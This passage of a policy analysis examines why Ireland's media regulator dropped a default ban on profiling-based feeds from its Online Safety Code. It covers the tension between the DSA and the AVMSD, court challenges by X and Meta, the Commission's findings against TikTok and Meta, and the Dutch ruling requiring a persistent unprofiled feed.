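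The regulator accepted that the DSA is a maximum harmonisation measure, but added that it applies "without prejudice" to the AVMSD. The main objection to the industry's argument is that the DSA leaves the AVMSD in force, and Article 28b(6) of the AVMSD allows member states to impose stricter measures on video platforms than the directive lists. If a rule on recommender systems counts as one, Ireland would be using a power that EU law gives it.

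In reply, CCIA Europe agreed that the DSA is without prejudice to the AVMSD, but said that national laws based on the directive must "strictly respect" its scope. Otherwise, a member state could avoid the DSA's limits by presenting any rule for video platforms as part of the AVMSD. Google similarly argued that Article 28b(6) does not cover other measures in Appendix 3, such as a duty to contact the authorities when a user's life is in danger, because they have nothing to do with regulating content on the platform.

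Google's point is weaker against rules on recommender systems, because a feed determines which content reaches a user. A rule that stopped platforms from sending a child a long run of dieting videos would fit the AVMSD's aim of protecting children from harmful content. Turning profiling-based feeds off by default for all users would be harder to defend, because it would also switch off harmless recommendations and apply to adults, whom Article 28b protects from a narrower range of content.

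Technology Ireland raised this kind of objection to the parental controls in the revised draft. It complained that the controls would let parents block harmless videos as well as harmful ones, while the AVMSD requires such controls only for content that may impair a child's development. A court that accepted this reasoning could apply it to a default that switches off harmless recommendations.

The December wording, which offered the default only as one way to reduce listed harms, was therefore legally safer than the campaigners' mandatory version.

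### X's challenge to the Code

X brought part of this dispute to court when it challenged the regulator's decision to adopt the Code. It objected to rules that require platforms to ban certain harmful videos in their terms and conditions, instead of controlling who can see them, and to suspend users who repeatedly break those terms. X argued that these rules went beyond Article 28b of the AVMSD, and that the DSA took precedence because it fully harmonised the area.

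Mr Justice Conleth Bradley rejected the challenge on 29 July 2025. He held in the High Court's *X Internet Unlimited Company v Coimisiún Na Meán* (2025) that the DSA treats the AVMSD as complementary, and that the DSA's status as a maximum harmonisation law had not displaced the directive or substantially curtailed it "in this specific context". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ireland*, he regarded the AVMSD as the more specific law for video-sharing platforms.

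The judgment weakens the claim that maximum harmonisation alone would defeat an Irish rule on recommender systems, but it does not decide whether such a rule would be lawful. The contested rules concerned terms and conditions, which the AVMSD expressly lists among the measures for platforms to take. The list does not include recommender systems, so a rule on them would probably need to rely on Article 28b(6). TJ McIntyre, a law professor at University College Dublin, was also cautious, telling The Irish Times in *Ireland’s online safety code can continue but further legal challenges likely* (2025) that the ruling was important in the narrow sense that the age assurance rules could continue for the time being.

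In January 2026 Bradley allowed X to appeal, accepting that it had raised legitimate questions about how the DSA and the AVMSD interact (Gallagher, 2026, *X permitted to appeal High Court dismissal of challenge*). The Court of Appeal may rule only on six questions, which Casemine's *Certified-Point Appeals under s.38 Broadcasting Act 2009* describes. One is whether Article 28b(6) could serve as an alternative basis for the contested rules. An answer could show how much room Ireland has for stricter measures of other kinds, though none of the questions is about recommender systems. The appeal had no hearing date when the High Court gave permission, according to The Journal's *X granted permission to bring Court of Appeal case*.

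The regulator had neither ruling when it decided in May 2024. But it knew that platforms were willing to sue, because Reddit and Tumblr had already gone to the High Court to contest their designation as video-sharing platforms. The regulator did not give the risk of litigation as a reason for its decision.

### Whether the European Commission blocked the measure

Ryan offered another explanation on the day the revised draft came out, telling RTÉ that the European Commission appeared to have blocked Ireland from reining in the large technology companies. This was his inference; in a radio interview the same day he said, "We do not know why there was this U-turn".

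Coimisiún na Meán wrote in its response that it had engaged with the European Commission about the consultation draft and the revised draft. In the foreword to the final Code, Hodnett described working closely with the European Commission to align the Code with the DSA. Neither document records what the European Commission said about recommender systems. The European Commission could have discouraged the measure in private, but the regulator also had its own reasons to prefer the DSA.

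The formal notification provides little evidence either way, because the notified draft contained no recommender measure. CCIA Europe asked the European Commission to issue a detailed opinion telling the regulator to amend the draft. The European Commission did not do so, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Statement on the Online Safety Code* says that the regulator received no comments from the European Commission or any member state. The European Commission therefore raised no formal objection to a Code that industry said conflicted with the DSA, but it may still have objected to a mandatory default.

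### The case for acting at EU level

Simon McGarr, a solicitor who runs a data protection consultancy, thought the regulator had probably made the right choice, though he considered many criticisms of the draft Code valid. He told RTÉ that the DSA had more "potential teeth" and would involve more decision-making across the EU. Decisions about algorithms affect users in every member state, so he thought it better for European regulators to agree on an approach and for Ireland then to help enforce it.

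McGarr pointed to data protection, where regulators in other countries have complained that Ireland acts as a bottleneck. Ireland might face similar disputes if it wrote its own rules for feeds across the EU. Campaigners saw this EU-wide reach as an advantage.

They also expected the European route to be slow. Ryan said people relying on the DSA would wait a long time, "probably for very little". Niamh McDonald of the Hope and Courage Collective, which works against online hate, argued that platforms would keep removing harmful posts only after their own systems had spread them. She called this "effectively still self-regulation". McGarr acknowledged that the regulator had not yet shown what it would do under the DSA.

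## What EU law requires of recommender systems, and what has followed

The regulator relied on the DSA instead of a proposal about default settings, but the DSA has no rule on which feed a new user gets. It requires platforms to explain their feeds and protect children. Platforms that are large enough must also manage risks and offer a feed that doesn't use profiling.

### The duties in the DSA

Article 27 of the DSA, as published by the Council of the European Union, applies to online platforms in general. It requires them to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Article 27(3) adds a requirement only for platforms that offer several ways to order a feed. They must provide a control, "directly and easily accessible" from the section where the feed appears,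 that lets users change their preferred option at any time.

Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. These measures could easily involve recommender systems, although the article does not mention them. It also bans adverts based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Platforms do not have to collect extra personal data to find out users' ages. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from Articles 27 and 28 unless they run a VLOP.

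Articles 34 and 35 apply only to VLOPs and the largest search engines. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors and mental well-being. The assessment must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects those risks. Under Article 35, they must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. The regulator used the same three adjectives for the general duty in Appendix 3.

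Article 38 requires VLOPs to provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that is not based on profiling. A platform that offers an unprofiled home page must therefore also offer an unprofiled version of its short-video feed. The article does not set the default, so a VLOP may start every new user on a profiled feed, provided that the alternative is easy to reach.

The duty to offer an unprofiled option was already in force when the regulator opened its consultation. The rules for the largest services began to apply to the first nineteen on 25 August 2023, according to Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech's *Fixing recommender systems*. Amazon asked the EU's General Court in July 2023 to release it from the duty to offer this option, but lost the case, *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025).

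The DSA is stricter about advertising than about feeds. Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses special category data, such as religion. The DSA has no equivalent ban for recommended videos, so the GDPR determines whether a platform may use a person's religion to choose the next video. The Irish special category default would have addressed that difference directly.

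### Whether Article 35 could require a default

Article 35 contains an open list of possible measures, including changes to a platform's interface and "testing and adapting" its recommender systems. A recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman adds that very large online platforms may need to "mitigate the negative effects of personalised recommendations". If a platform's own research showed that profiling was drawing teenagers into self-harm videos, and warnings and reset buttons had failed to stop it, turning profiling off by default might be the only effective measure left.

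Turning profiling off by default for every user on every VLOP would be much harder to justify. Measures under Article 35 must be tailored to specific risks and take account of fundamental rights, whereas a general default would also remove harmless recommendations from adults at no particular risk. Platforms would argue that the EU legislature had considered profiling in Article 38 and chose only to require that users be offered an option without it. They could also point to Article 36, under which the European Commission can require a platform to act in a crisis but the platform still chooses the specific measures.

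Article 35 could therefore probably support an order that one platform turn profiling-based feeds off by default, as a remedy based on evidence about that platform. Such an order would be easiest to justify for children. After a public consultation, the European Commission could also recommend the same default to all VLOPs in guidelines under Article 35(3), but guidelines would not bind them.

Data protection law may push platforms some way towards a neutral starting point. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advises platforms to "present options equally" and not to nudge users towards profiling. A feed that is profiled from the first video is hard to reconcile with that advice. Platforms could follow it by asking each new user to choose, with neither feed selected in advance. This would be fairer than the present arrangement,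 but it would still not turn profiling off by default.

### The 2025 guidelines on minors

In May 2024, the regulator promised to help develop guidelines under Article 28, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025) announced them on 14 July 2025. They recommend measures against risks including grooming, harmful content and addictive behaviour. One measure sets a default for accounts rather than feeds. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that platforms should make minors' accounts private unless the user changes the setting.

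The law firm A&L Goodbody summarises the advice on profiling in *Protection of minors on online platforms* (2025). Recommender systems should not capture "all or most of minors' activities on the platform". They also should not rely on "implicit engagement-based signals", such as watch time and click-through rates, unless the platform has assessed whether this is in minors' best interests.

For children, this comes fairly close to what the campaigners wanted, because most profiled feeds rely on watch time and clicks. But the exception is significant because the platform carries out the assessment itself. Platforms could apparently also keep profiling children based on interests the children have stated. Under Article 28(4), the guidelines are meant to assist platforms, so departing from them does not automatically breach the DSA.

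### Who enforces what

Under Article 56 of the DSA, only the European Commission can enforce the extra duties on VLOPs, including those in Articles 34, 35 and 38. Both the European Commission and the regulator in the country where a VLOP is established can enforce Articles 27 and 28 against it, but the national regulator may act only if the European Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. Coimisiún na Meán alone supervises smaller platforms established in Ireland.

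The regulator therefore cannot fine a VLOP for failing to offer an unprofiled feed. If the feed exists but users struggle to find it, the regulator can act under Article 27(3). It can also use Article 25, which bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It can order a platform to end an infringement, make the platform's commitments binding, and impose fines.

### Two users on two platforms

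Suppose an adult and a 15-year-old each open accounts on a VLOP and a smaller video platform. Both platforms are established in Ireland, and the smaller one has 200 employees, so it is not exempt from Articles 27 and 28. The table compares the rules for these accounts under the DSA with the mandatory default that campaigners wanted.

| User and platform | Under the DSA | With a mandatory Irish default |
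|---|---|---|
| Adult, VLOP | The platform may start with a profiled feed, but must explain it and offer an unprofiled one that is easy to reach | Starts on the unprofiled feed and may switch profiling on |
| 15-year-old, VLOP | As for the adult, plus a high level of safety and no adverts based on profiling; guidelines advise against relying on watch time and clicks | Starts on the unprofiled feed, whatever the platform thinks is in a minor's best interests |
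| Adult, smaller platform | An explanation of the feed, but no right under the DSA to an unprofiled one | Gains an unprofiled feed and starts on it |
| 15-year-old, smaller platform | An explanation, a high level of safety and no adverts based on profiling; the same guidelines apply | Gains an unprofiled feed and starts on it |

Adults on smaller platforms would have gained the most from having profiling-based feeds off by default, because without that default they have to rely on the GDPR to object to profiling.

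The default would also have protected a 15-year-old who gave a false age. A platform that believes she is 18 will not apply its measures for minors, but the default would have applied to users of every age. She could, however, have switched profiling on herself. The guidelines cover how a platform should handle a minor's data, so a platform that followed them would have to consider her interests even if she wanted the profiled feed.

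The text of December 2023 would have guaranteed none of these changes.

### The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings about these companies' recommender systems. Preliminary findings are the Commission's provisional view that a company has broken the law. They do not oblige the company to change anything, and the company can respond before the Commission decides whether to confirm them.

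The first set, in February 2026, concerned addictive design on TikTok. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU urges TikTok to change ‘addictive’ design* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender system. In the European Commission's view, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm users, including minors and vulnerable adults. It had also disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long people scrolled at night, according to Matheson's *EU Commission finds platform's addictive design breaches DSA*. The European Commission suggested that TikTok would need to change infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system.

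On 10 July 2026 the European Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram, as Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* describes. Both cases show that the Commission considers personalisation a risk that VLOPs must manage. But a platform could adapt its recommender system in many ways while leaving profiling on by default, for instance by showing fewer videos late at night.

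The third set is closest to the regulator's 2023 concern about videos that do harm as they build up. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of recommending a non-stop stream of personalised videos, including some that could hurt users' mental health and body image, as O'Donovan (2026) reported in *‘Rabbit hole’ TikTok feeds violate digital rules, says the European Commission*. The Commission had opened its investigation before the regulator chose the DSA route in May 2024. About two and a half years after that choice, the Commission reached a provisional view on the harm that had prompted the Irish proposal.

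### The Dutch case over Meta's unprofiled feed

In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta's Irish company to court over the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. It asked for urgent measures before the Dutch elections that October. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that users had trouble finding these feeds and could not make their choice last. The apps returned to a profiled feed by default at the start of every session and whenever a user moved between sections.

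The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It found that the design breached Articles 27(3) and 38, and that making people choose again and again led to "choice fatigue". It ordered Meta to do two things for Dutch users:

- keep a user's choice of an unprofiled feed when they move to another section or close and reopen the app;
- make that choice directly and easily accessible in the places where it was not, including Facebook's home page and the short-video sections of both platforms.

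Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months. The Court of Appeal suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, roughly three months after the ruling. About 4% of users were due to wait until mid-March while Meta fixed technical problems. This timetable supports the campaigners' view that platforms can change these settings fairly quickly under a court order.

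In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. It also rejected a complaint that Instagram's drop-down arrow was too obscure. The campaigners have overstated this judgment. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote that the court had confirmed Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct". In the English version, the court put "alleged" before that phrase, in a passage explaining why the claims were urgent. The court did not need to decide whether Meta had broken the DSA, because Meta had withdrawn its objections on that point to pursue them in full proceedings.

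The Dutch courts also left profiling on by default, so a user who does nothing still gets the profiled feed. Under the ruling, a user who switches profiling off no longer has to do so again the next day. Meta had already announced an unprofiled feed in 2023, although the headline of Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) could suggest that it had not offered one before.

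Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri warns that a ruling for Meta could allow it to restore the old design.

### The Irish investigations

Bits of Freedom had first complained to the Irish regulator. In April 2025, it and three other organisations, including EDRi, submitted a *Complaint against Meta Platforms* (2025) on behalf of an Irish user. A formal investigation began almost 13 months later, after the Dutch courts had ruled twice.

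On 5 May 2026 Coimisiún na Meán opened two investigations into Meta, one covering Facebook and the other Instagram. According to the regulator's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), it will examine whether users can select and change their preferred feed directly and easily, under Article 27(3), and whether the interfaces manipulate users away from the feed that isn't based on profiling, under Article 25(1). A breach could lead to a fine of up to 6% of turnover. Meta denied breaking the DSA and said it had made substantial changes to comply, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*.

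These investigations could achieve across the EU what the Dutch order achieved in one country, but they would only make the right to opt out work properly. In May 2024, the regulator said it would check whether recommender systems complied with Article 28. The investigations instead concern Articles 25 and 27, which protect users' choices at any age but do not require a feed to be safe for children.

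The regulator has no detailed guidance on what counts as an accessible control. As of July 2026, Fabbri notes, the European Commission had published no official interpretation of Article 27(3). In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research into how often users change their recommender settings, including how often they switch to a feed that isn't based on profiling. The results could show how much the default matters.

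YouTube may be next. EDRi's *Complaint against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) makes similar allegations about YouTube's unprofiled option. EDRi filed the complaint with the Belgian regulator in March, although Google's EU company is in Ireland.

Meta went to the High Court in July 2026 to stop the investigations. It argues that the regulator wrongly targeted its American parent company, because only the Irish subsidiary provides Facebook and Instagram in the EU, according to Echo Live's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*. The challenge does not depend on whether users can easily switch feeds.

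Elon Musk and X Holdings made much the same argument against an investigation into how X handles users' complaints. Mr Justice Barry O'Donnell rejected it in November 2026 and lifted the stay on the investigation, according to Irish Legal News' case report *High Court* (2026). Musk and X Holdings can raise the same issues again if the regulator finds against them. The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026) reports that O'Donnell meant his ruling to serve as a "form of lead judgment" for other cases. The ruling makes Meta's challenge look weaker but does not decide it.

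The DSA route has been slow, and the regulator has still faced litigation. An Irish default might not have been quicker, because X has also challenged the Code in court.

### Proposals for new legislation

Some supporters of a stricter rule have turned to the Irish parliament. Echo Live's report on the experiment with male test accounts covered a call for the government to back a bill that would force social media firms to turn off their recommender algorithms. An Irish act would face the same harmonisation objection as an Irish code, because Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is addressed to member states as a whole. The recital leaves room for national laws that pursue other legitimate aims, but protecting people from harmful feeds is very close to the DSA's aim.

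The EU legislature could avoid this problem by writing a default into EU law. In 2025 the European Commission was preparing a consumer protection law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with practices such as addictive design and unfair personalisation. The industry's survey on the benefits of personalisation was part of the debate over the Act. An EU default would also cover platforms established outside Ireland, which no Irish code or act could reach in the same way.
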